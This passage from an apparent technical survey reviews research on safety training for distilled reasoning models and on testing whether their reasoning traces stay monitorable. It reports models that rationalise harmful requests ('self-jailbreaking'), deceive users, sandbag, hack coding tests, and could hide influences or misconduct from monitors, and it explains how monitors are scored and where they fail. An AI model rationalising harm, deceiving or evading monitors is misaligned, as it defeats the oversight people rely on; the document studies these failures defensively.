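| None | 0.37 | 26% | 46.3% | 0.73 | 40% | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 25% | 42.6% | 0.49 | 29% | 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 41% | 39.6% | 0.75 | 43% | 60.1% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 59% | 46.9% | 0.78 | 51% | 74.7% |
| Reward training | 0.78 | 66% | 49.5% | 0.81 | 58% | 75.2% |

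Reward training produced the safest version of both models without hurting their performance in mathematics. SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe, and R2D-R1 lowered its AIME score by 14 points. The researchers conclude that SFT is not enough for robust safety.

The table also supports a narrower conclusion. On AttaQ, the DeepSeek student did 0.39 better with STAR-1 than with SafeChain, whereas replacing SFT on STAR-1 with reward training added only 0.02. The choice of traces made far more difference than the choice between imitation and reward. STAR-1 has only about 1,000 examples, and its traces reason from written safety policies, much as in deliberative alignment. (The comparison between collections isn't perfectly even, because the researchers trained on STAR-1 for five passes and on the larger collections for one, having found that longer training on those damaged reasoning.)

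STAR-1 helped Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, less than it helped the DeepSeek student. Granite gained only 0.02 on AttaQ from the same traces, so it finished with a lower score than the DeepSeek student despite starting with a higher one. The researchers suspect that the traces' style didn't match Granite's, because DeepSeek-R1 generated them and Granite assigned them a lower probability than the DeepSeek student did.

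These scores don't measure one drawback of reward training. The reward model scored the whole response, including the trace, so training encouraged reasoning that looked safe. Baker and colleagues found that this kind of pressure can lead a model to hide misconduct from a monitor. Jia and colleagues did not test for this effect, and they report no test for unnecessary refusals. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, so some of the extra safety might be excess caution.

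### Harmless traces that weaken refusal

A student can also become less safe when its training data contain nothing about safety. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open models that had learned to reason from mathematics, science or code. They gave the models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without trying to trick them into answering. The original models, before reasoning training, gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time.

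The reasoning traces often show how a model comes to answer a harmful request. One model was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. Its trace described card theft as a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and the model wrote the plan. Other models generated the justification that the request was hypothetical, that it was for a story, or that the act might be legal in another country. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model generates the excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to invent. It accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

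The models could still recognise harmful requests. When the researchers asked three of them to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. The excuses also seem to have influenced whether the models complied. After a model wrote one, its internal activations indicated that it judged the request less harmful and was more ready to comply. Neither measure changed much when the researchers had it write a different sentence at the same point. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse restored many refusals.

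Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. The s1.1 models learned from about 1,000 science and mathematics traces, in which the researchers found none of the usual excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". The reward-trained mathematics model from Huan and colleagues' study behaved the same way, so imitation is not the only cause.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* provides a more controlled comparison. Ren and colleagues gave harmful requests to the Qwen3-14B students they had trained on mathematics solutions with and without exploratory traces. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the worst possible rating.

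| Training | Responses that rationalise the request | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| Solutions without traces | 31.0% | 23.3% |
| The same solutions with traces | 67.3% | 53.7% |

The problems and final solutions were identical, so the traces must account for most of the loss. The researchers suggest that long traces teach a student to try another approach whenever it gets stuck, and that it may come to treat its own reluctance to help as one more obstacle. If so, the harm comes from the same habit that made the student better at mathematics, and deleting the traces would lose most of that improvement.

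During training with traces, rationalising and successful attacks rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, but it agrees with Yong and Bach's experiments on individual sentences. Ren's students were base models without safety training, so the result shows a weak tendency to refuse getting weaker, not how quickly traces would erode refusals that a developer had trained deliberately.

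### How much safety data repairs the damage

Yong and Bach repaired most of the damage to the model's safety by adding 50 random examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 or so reasoning traces behind s1.1-7B and training it again from the same starting point. They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety traces | Llama student | With 50 safety traces |
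|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Requests reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| The start of a compliant answer supplied | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| Wild Jailbreak, a varied set of tricks | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The first model's reasoning scores did not suffer. A developer who teaches reasoning by imitation therefore has little excuse for leaving safety examples out.

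The repair was weaker against requests that disguised their purpose, and more data of the same kind hardly helped. Training on all of STAR-1 left a failure rate of 21.4% on Wild Jailbreak, compared with 24.6% for the Llama student trained on 50 examples. RECAP, a method built around flawed reasoning, had a rate of 11.3%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety traces need to include adversarial requests as well as openly malicious ones.

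In about 37% of the repaired model's safe responses, the reasoning trace still contained an attempt at self-jailbreaking, but the model went on to refuse.

### What could reconcile the results

The quality of the examples best explains these results. Claude Sonnet 4 learned little from transcripts that merely showed good conduct, and little from advice without the final rewrite. The DeepSeek student learned nothing useful from SafeChain and a great deal from STAR-1. In each case the weaker and stronger training sets covered similar subjects, and a developer who had tried only the weaker one would have decided that imitation doesn't work. Good data also brings the results of imitation closer to those of reward training, both in Anthropic's experience and on AttaQ, where the gap between SFT on STAR-1 and reward training was small.

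Safe conduct also depends on how closely training matches use. Chat-based safety training did not prepare Claude for work as an agent, mathematics traces did not prepare s1.1 for harmful requests, and training on plain harmful requests did not fully prepare s1.1 for disguised ones. In situations that training did not cover, the student model falls back on other habits. Training on reasons seems to extend safe conduct further into such situations than training on examples alone. *Beyond SFT* and *Self-Jailbreaking* test whether a model will help someone do harm, while the two Anthropic studies test whether it will do harm on its own initiative. Success on one kind of test does not guarantee success on the other.

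Model size probably plays a part, but the evidence for it is weaker. Jia and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a small model may copy the wording of an ethical argument without being able to apply it to a new case. But the imitation stage of deliberative alignment worked much better in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size. The newer model's stronger reasoning may explain the difference. Greater size also did not prevent self-jailbreaking in models of up to 32 billion parameters, the largest tested.

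None of these studies varied all three factors together. A useful experiment would train small and large students on advice like Anthropic's, with and without the rewriting step, and test them on both harmful requests and dilemmas they face themselves. Until then, a developer should mix safety examples into the reasoning data from the start, have the teacher consult an explained policy when writing them, and improve the reasons in a second pass before training any student on them. The developer should also keep at least one test that looks nothing like the training examples and never use it to improve the data.

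## Testing whether the trained model can still be monitored

Even if a developer reads every training trace, the student's own traces can still leave out what drove its answers. The small model trained on flawless iGSM derivations wrote invalid ones once the problems got long. To detect such omissions, the developer has to test the student on cases where something other than the trace shows what influenced the answer, and the easiest way to get these cases is to introduce the influence deliberately.

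### Planting a hint

In an intervention test, the developer gives the model two versions of the same question. The control version is the plain question, and the other adds a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", or pressure, such as a warning that a good score will count against the model. The model attempts each version many times. If it answers B in 20% of attempts without the hint and 50% with it, the hint must have changed some of its answers. A monitor then reads the traces of the hinted attempts, without the final answers, and judges whether the hint influenced each attempt.

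OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) combines intervention, process and outcome-property tests in a suite of 13 evaluations. A process test uses problems with only a few valid solutions and checks whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. An outcome-property test uses behaviour that the developer can verify from the output, such as a rewritten unit test, and checks whether the monitor can predict it from the trace. Baker and colleagues' work on coding hacks used this kind of test.

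Intervention tests are easy to run, because a developer can add a hint to almost any question. But they measure whether a model reports an influence on its answer, and a model that openly mentions a hint, such as a professor's opinion, might still hide a hack. A developer therefore also needs some outcome-property tests.

### Sensitivity, specificity and their product

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does:

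- *Sensitivity* is the share of attempts with the behaviour that the monitor flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of attempts without the behaviour that the monitor leaves alone.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies a monitor's sensitivity by its specificity to get a single score, called g-mean². A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0, as does a monitor that never flags anything.

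More familiar measures don't allow a fair comparison between two models, because they depend on how often each model misbehaves. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post, explains this problem for F1, a common score that combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct). For example, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 might check 1,000 traces. If 500 contain a hack, it catches 400 and raises 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.84. If only 50 do, it catches 40 and raises 95 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.43. The product of sensitivity and specificity is 0.72 in both cases, but a developer who used F1 would conclude that the better-behaved model was harder to monitor.

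Some papers report the square root of the product, which would be 0.85 here, so scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

### How often the monitor catches what the hint caused

Sensitivity is harder to measure in an intervention test because we can't tell which answers the hint caused. If a model answers B in half its attempts with the hint, it would have given some of those B answers without it, and the monitor is correct not to flag them.

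In October 2026 two groups independently worked out what the data can show. One was at OpenAI, and the other was Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*. Let p₀ be the rate of the hinted answer without the hint, p₁ the rate with it, and D the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. Of those answers, the hint must have caused at least the share

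R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The monitor's true detection rate, meaning the share of hint-caused answers that it flags, then lies between two bounds:

max(0, (D + R − 1) / R) ≤ true rate ≤ min(1, D / R)

Suppose p₁ is 0.5, p₀ is 0.2 and D is 0.7. Then R is 0.6 and the lower bound is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The upper bound is 1, because 0.7 / 0.6 is more than 1.

Out of 100 attempts with the hint, 50 give the hinted answer, and about 20 of these would have given it without the hint. The hint therefore caused about 30 of the answers. The monitor flags 35 of the 50. At best, these include all 30 that the hint caused, for a detection rate of 100%. At worst, they include all 20 that the hint did not cause and only 15 of the 30 that it did, for a rate of 50%.

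The hint may also have steered the model away from the hinted answer in some attempts. If it did so in 10, it must have caused the hinted answer in 40 others to give the same totals, and the detection rate lies between 62.5% and 87.5%. This range is still within the bounds, as Fu and colleagues prove it must be.

OpenAI's existing metric uses the upper bound as its sensitivity, so it would give this monitor a sensitivity of 100%. More attempts would not determine the true sensitivity, because every value between the bounds is consistent with the same rates. Hinting at an answer the model rarely gives unprompted would narrow the bounds. With p₀ = 0.02 and the same p₁ and D, they are 69% and 73%. With p₀ = 0, both equal D.

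The definition leaves out cases where a model relies on a hint to reach an answer it would have reached anyway, and the bounds do not cover them.

### Discarding hints that had no effect

Chance can also make a useless hint look effective. With 30 attempts at each version, about half of the problems where the hint does nothing will still show a small rise. The monitor has nothing to detect on these problems, so including them distorts its score.

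Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe OpenAI's remedy. They randomly split the 30 attempts at each version of a problem into groups of 18 and 12. They use the 18 to decide whether to include the problem, which requires a rise of more than 1.96 standard errors, and the 12 to calculate the score. Using the same attempts for both would favour problems with lucky results and carry that luck into the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, they report no result.

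This correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. During a frontier reward-training run, the hint mostly stopped causing the model to sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. The model had seemed to become harder to monitor for sandbagging because the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for signs of it.

The filter can leave few usable problems when a developer tests a small student model. For DeepSeek's distilled models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, about 16% to 24% of AIME and GPQA problems qualify. On MATH, an easier mathematics set, only 3% to 5% do, which is too few to report results.

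### Imitation, reward and self-distillation compared

Fu and colleagues also ran the closest direct test of whether imitation can make a model easier to monitor. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B in three ways, starting from the original model each time, on material drawn from 3,810 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one had an addition.

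| What the addition does | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies missing evidence | 636 | A clinical finding that points to a diagnosis |
| Suggests an answer | 1,284 | "My tentative guess is 50" |
| Asks for a wrong answer | 1,606 | A fictional assessment that penalises expertise |
| Encourages deception | 284 | Brock broke the treadmill and would be embarrassed to admit it |

For SFT, a frozen copy of each model wrote traces and answers under a private instruction to explain what part the addition played, including when the model rejected or ignored it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then screened the results for invented influences, answers that contradicted the reasoning, and leaks of the private instruction, and made small repairs without changing the answers. The researchers deleted the instruction and trained on the remaining 2,874 to 3,284 examples per model. They did not filter for correct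 answers, so this recipe adds no outcome reward.

For reward training, a judge model scored each attempt in two calls. In one call, it received only the answer and checked whether the addition encouraged it. In the other, it received only the trace and checked whether the trace gave the addition as a reason and committed to the encouraged answer. An attempt received +4 if both conditions were met, −2 if only one was, and 0 if neither was.

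In on-policy self-distillation, the student wrote its own attempts, and the frozen copy assigned probabilities to each token, once with the private instruction and once without. Training moved the student towards a mixture of these two sets of probabilities, with more weight on tokens where the instruction changed the probabilities. The loss excluded the final answer.

The researchers tested all the models on twelve tasks from MonitorBench, a separate benchmark, using three monitors that had played no part in the training. In the table, each score is sensitivity times specificity, multiplied by 100. The first figure in each cell uses the lower bound on sensitivity and the second uses the upper bound. (Specificity here comes only from the prompts with the addition.)

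| Model and training | Monitor: Qwen3-32B | Monitor: Llama3.3-70B | Monitor: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 63.6–69.1 | 56.0–60.4 | 69.4–75.9 |
| … SFT | 70.5–75.6 | 64.4–69.0 | 78.2–83.0 |
| … reward | 70.4–71.9 | 58.9–65.4 | 83.1–83.8 |
| … self-distillation | 69.6–73.3 | 63.8–69.3 | 72.9–82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 64.3–69.4 | 55.2–59.5 | 68.3–73.5 |
| … SFT | 70.3–73.0 | 59.7–62.3 | 72.3–75.5 |
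| … reward | 65.1–70.9 | 61.3–65.3 | 68.4–74.3 |
| … self-distillation | 66.0–69.4 | 59.3–64.9 | 70.3–74.5 |
| Mistral 24B, original | 36.0–43.3 | 39.9–48.1 | 36.6–45.8 |
| … SFT | 42.7–57.2 | 44.5–55.5 | 50.6–65.3 |
| … reward | 52.1–63.7 | 45.7–57.3 | 61.6–76.3 |
| … self-distillation | 40.3–50.9 | 39.7–50.9 | 45.8–57.2 |

The upper score rose in all 27 comparisons with an original model, and the lower score rose in 26. Averaged over models and monitors, reward training raised the lower score by 8.6 points, SFT by 7.1 and self-distillation by 4.3. Reward training leads because of its results on Mistral; on the two Qwen models, SFT gained 6.4 points and reward training 5.1. These differences are weak evidence about which method is best, because SFT had four passes over its data and more tuning, while the other two had one pass each, and the researchers trained each model only once.

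The averages hide large differences between tasks. SFT raised Qwen3.5-9B's upper score on deception by 35 to 50 points, depending on the monitor, but lowered its score on a contract-reading task by 31 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. Sometimes a score rose with one monitor and fell with another, so a developer's conclusion could depend on which one they used. After reward training, Qwen3.5-4B's upper score for sandbagging on science questions rose from 87 to 99 with GPT-OSS-120B and fell from 80 to 24 with Llama3.3-70B.

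### What the comparison leaves open

Fu and colleagues did not measure task accuracy, so nobody knows whether the models lost any ability in exchange for the gains. The models could well have learned some mistakes from the SFT data, which still included wrong answers. The reward also had no term for accuracy.

More worryingly, the reward gives +4 to a model that deceives and admits it in the trace, but 0 to one that stays honest. Training on this reward could teach a model to give in to pressure more often, as long as it cites the pressure as its reason. The scores would not show this increase, because they measure only how visible the influence is.

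In one example, training made the model's misconduct easier to detect but did not stop it. The model plays a product manager whose VPN app is advertised as private but collects user data, and is told that the app will get fewer downloads unless the manager promotes privacy. The original Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it rejected this pressure, then promoted the app as private anyway. After each kind of training, the model still promoted the app as private, but it gave downloads as the reason in its trace. All three monitors flagged the trained models' traces every time and almost never flagged the original model's.

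The SFT traces also differed from those in most reasoning recipes. They were short explanations in the visible response, averaging roughly 180 to 290 tokens including the answer, and the researchers had switched off Qwen's separate thinking mode. More importantly, the traces were written to disclose what had influenced the answer. The experiment is good evidence that imitation can teach disclosure when the examples contain it, but a developer who trains on ordinary mathematics traces can't expect the same result.

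The researchers also did not test models told to hide their reasons, although MonitorBench includes such tests. They conclude that the scores improved, which does not prove that the traces became more faithful.

### Training a model to admit a shortcut

Earlier work had used SFT in a similar way to prepare a model for reward training. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to acknowledge when a hint had led it to a wrong answer, which they call verbalisation fine-tuning. They then gave the model reward training in environments where hints it had not seen during SFT pointed to the wrong answers that earned a high reward. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), a summary from the company Scale AI, reports that admissions rose from 11% to 94%.

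So the model continued to disclose hints after reward training that encouraged it to exploit them, which is what a developer combining imitation with reward training would want. The method does not try to stop the exploitation. It is also unclear how well the method works on other kinds of hints, because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the unseen hints were similar to the ones used in training.

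Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, set a harder standard. A good trace should let a reader predict what the model would have done if the prompt had been different. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a two-choice question with a hint and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
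3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to state the hint's influence correctly. It gets up to ten tries to make the simulator succeed.
4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

A model can't do well here by always attributing its answer to the hint, because the simulator will then make wrong predictions whenever the hint had no effect. By the standards of the earlier audit, this procedure involves a lot of selection, because it filters repeatedly and penalises failures. But it selects for how much a trace reveals, as in Bakker and Anwar's experiments, not for whether the model follows the hint.

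Training used six kinds of hint, and testing added six more. With gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, the monitor's score (a geometric mean, out of 100) rose by about 35 points. In a direct comparison, the method gained 27 points and verbalisation fine-tuning 5, though Hase and Potts ran that comparison themselves. Rewriting poor traces was five times as efficient as reward training alone, and it generalised better.

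The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points on questions that changed in more general ways, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The training also did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer. A model that has learned to report that a professor favours B may still fail to report that a professor's doubts steered it away from B. A developer who tested only hints that argue for an answer would have missed this failure.

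### Students of ordinary reasoning traces

Two studies tested students that had copied DeepSeek-R1's traces without any special training in disclosure. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) took GPQA questions on which a hint changed the model's answer and had four frontier models judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model acknowledged it 54.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Qwen3-8B. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to imitation, but a student that has copied a teacher's long, seemingly open traces can still fail to acknowledge nearly half of the hints that change its answers.

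Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, pairing Qwen2.5 models with DeepSeek's distilled versions of the same architecture. At each step of the trace, they checked whether the model's internal activations already favoured the correct answer and whether the trace had already stated it, then recorded how often the two agreed.

| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
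|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14B | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32B | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Training on a reasoning model's traces made almost no difference at one model size, helped at another and hurt at the third. When the written reasoning didn't match how the model reached its answer, the model had most often already settled on the answer and kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of those steps left accuracy unchanged.

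This measures when a model settles on an answer, and a low score need not mean that a monitor would fail. A model that settles early may still give its true reasons, and it is sensible to keep checking an answer. But the results do not support the idea that imitating long traces by itself makes a student's writing reflect its computation.

### What ordinary reward training does to traces

Imitation also has to be compared with reward training that ignores the traces. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for 800 steps on different kinds of problem, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. Both models had already learned by imitation to write long traces. The table gives the average change in sensitivity times specificity, a product that ranges from 0 to 1.

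| Training problems | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All kinds mixed | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column uses the best checkpoint from that period, so its figures are somewhat high. Still, most of the gain came early, and mathematics and science showed no later gain. Science training made Qwen3-4B harder to monitor on code and sandbagging tests. The correlation between task scores and monitorability was weak and sometimes negative.

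The instruction-following data worked well even when it came last. Adding 600 steps of it after 600 steps on the other problems raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the distilled model's from 0.42 to 0.57. This suggests that a developer who already plans a reward stage after imitation could add such data with little extra effort. Allowing longer answers during training, or using very hard problems, reduced the benefit.

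Rewarding a model for bad conduct can lead it to rationalise that conduct in its reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded copies of Llama 3 8B for one habit each, such as complying with harmful requests or always recommending the riskier option. They then gave each copy written principles that contradicted its habit. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and wrote more motivated reasoning to justify doing so. In one trace, a model argued that a racist essay would do good by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

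The researchers used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor and showed it each answer with and without the trace. In a growing number of cases, the monitor detected a violation from the answer alone but missed it when it also read the justification in the trace. The trace misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable monitor, in at most 2 out of about 60 cases.

A trace can therefore make a monitor worse, even when it is faithful, if the reasoning it records was biased from the start. Imitation doesn't prevent this when the teacher reasons the same way, since Koghuashvili's student models picked up the habit from SFT alone.

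At a much larger scale, OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its frontier reward-training runs and then changed little. Two runs at one company are limited evidence, but they agree with the pattern in the small models. Rewarding models only for correct answers does not currently seem to make their traces much harder to monitor.

Developers can also change the training update instead of the reward. Jia, Benton and Easley tried several ways to stop the update from strengthening direct links between the prompt and the answer, so that the model learned to pass more of the relevant information through the trace. In a code-repair task with a flawed reward, this made hacks easier to see in the trace.

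### Length and control

OpenAI found that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. A smaller model that thinks longer can come close to a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Some of the earlier recipes, such as training on compressed traces or on actions and summaries, left students writing much less. No one has tested whether those students became harder to monitor, but OpenAI's finding is a good reason to check.

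Follow-up questions can recover some of what a short trace leaves out. After the model answers, the developer asks, for example, whether it used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning trace behind the reply, especially for models that had reasoned briefly, but reading the reply alone helped less.

A model that can control its reasoning trace could hide things from a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability by giving models instructions about their traces, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Across 13 models, the success rate on more than 13,000 tasks ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noticed in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and kept doing so.

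Larger models had more control over their reasoning traces. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and rose slightly when they were told in the prompt that someone was monitoring them. During reward training on mathematics, it fell by more than a factor of ten in an open 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. SFT may instead increase control, since OpenAI's later work found that model-generated data can do so. However, following an instruction to write in lowercase is only a proxy for evading a monitor, and a low control score does not rule out other ways for traces to become uninformative.

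### A test protocol

The following steps combine these methods into a test that a developer can run on any student.

1. *Test the starting model as well.* Run everything on the model before SFT, after SFT and after any reward training. Where possible, include a reward-trained model built from the same start.
2. *Hold back some kinds of intervention.* Use persuading hints, dissuading hints, pressure to underperform and incentives to deceive. Keep at least one whole kind out of the training data and out of every decision about the recipe. Include some hints that are irrelevant, to catch a student that mentions every hint.
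3. *Choose outcomes that are rare without the hint.* This keeps the bounds close together. Make at least 30 attempts at each version, and use separate attempts to select the problems and to compute the scores.
4. *Use monitors that had no part in curation.* A model that screened, rewrote or rewarded the traces has already shaped what the student writes, and may accept the very traces it selected. Use one monitor of the size that will run in deployment and one that is much stronger.
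5. *Show each monitor three things in turn:* the answer alone, the trace alone, and both.
6. *Add tests with verified misconduct.* Give the student coding tasks on which cheating is possible, and confirm each hack by comparing files or running hidden tests.
7. *Ask the student to hide its reasons.* Repeat some tests with an instruction to leave the hint out of the trace, and measure how well the student can control its trace in general.
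8. *Report the whole result.* Give both bounds, the specificity with and without the hint, the share of problems that qualified, the rate of the bad behaviour itself, task accuracy and trace length.

The coding tasks in step 6 need checking by hand. A common design limits solutions to a fraction of the length of a reference solution, on the assumption that only a cheat could pass. In one such task, the reference had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. A monitor that correctly found no cheating there would have been scored as wrong.

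A developer with access to the model's parameters can add a test that needs no hint. Jia, Benton and Easley measured how strongly the answer depends on the prompt's tokens and on the trace's. Heavy dependence on the prompt suggests that the model is bypassing its written reasoning. This measure ranked their two models in the same order as the hint test. A simpler measure, which blocks the answer's access to the trace and records how much the answer changes, ranked them the wrong way round.

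Different failures call for different repairs.

| Result after SFT | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weak monitor's sensitivity falls | The trace is harder to follow | A stronger monitor, or a teacher with more explicit traces |
| Every monitor's sensitivity falls | The trace may omit the influence | Examples that state what influenced the answer |
| Specificity falls | The student mentions hints that had no effect | Examples in which the hint plays no part |
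| A monitor does worse with the trace than without it | The student rationalises | Check the teacher for motivated reasoning |
| Only the held-back hints fail | The student learned to report particular hints | More kinds of intervention in training |
| Too few problems qualify | The hints barely affect the student | Stronger hints, with no verdict until then |

The number of verified hacks limits how small a change the test can detect. With 50 hacks and a sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is about 6 points. To detect a 5-point difference between two models at two standard errors, the developer needs about 500 verified hacks from each, and repeated attempts at the same problem provide less information than attempts at different ones. A student that rarely hacks may not produce that many. The developer can then report how rare the misconduct was, but has no good estimate of how often a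 monitor would catch it.
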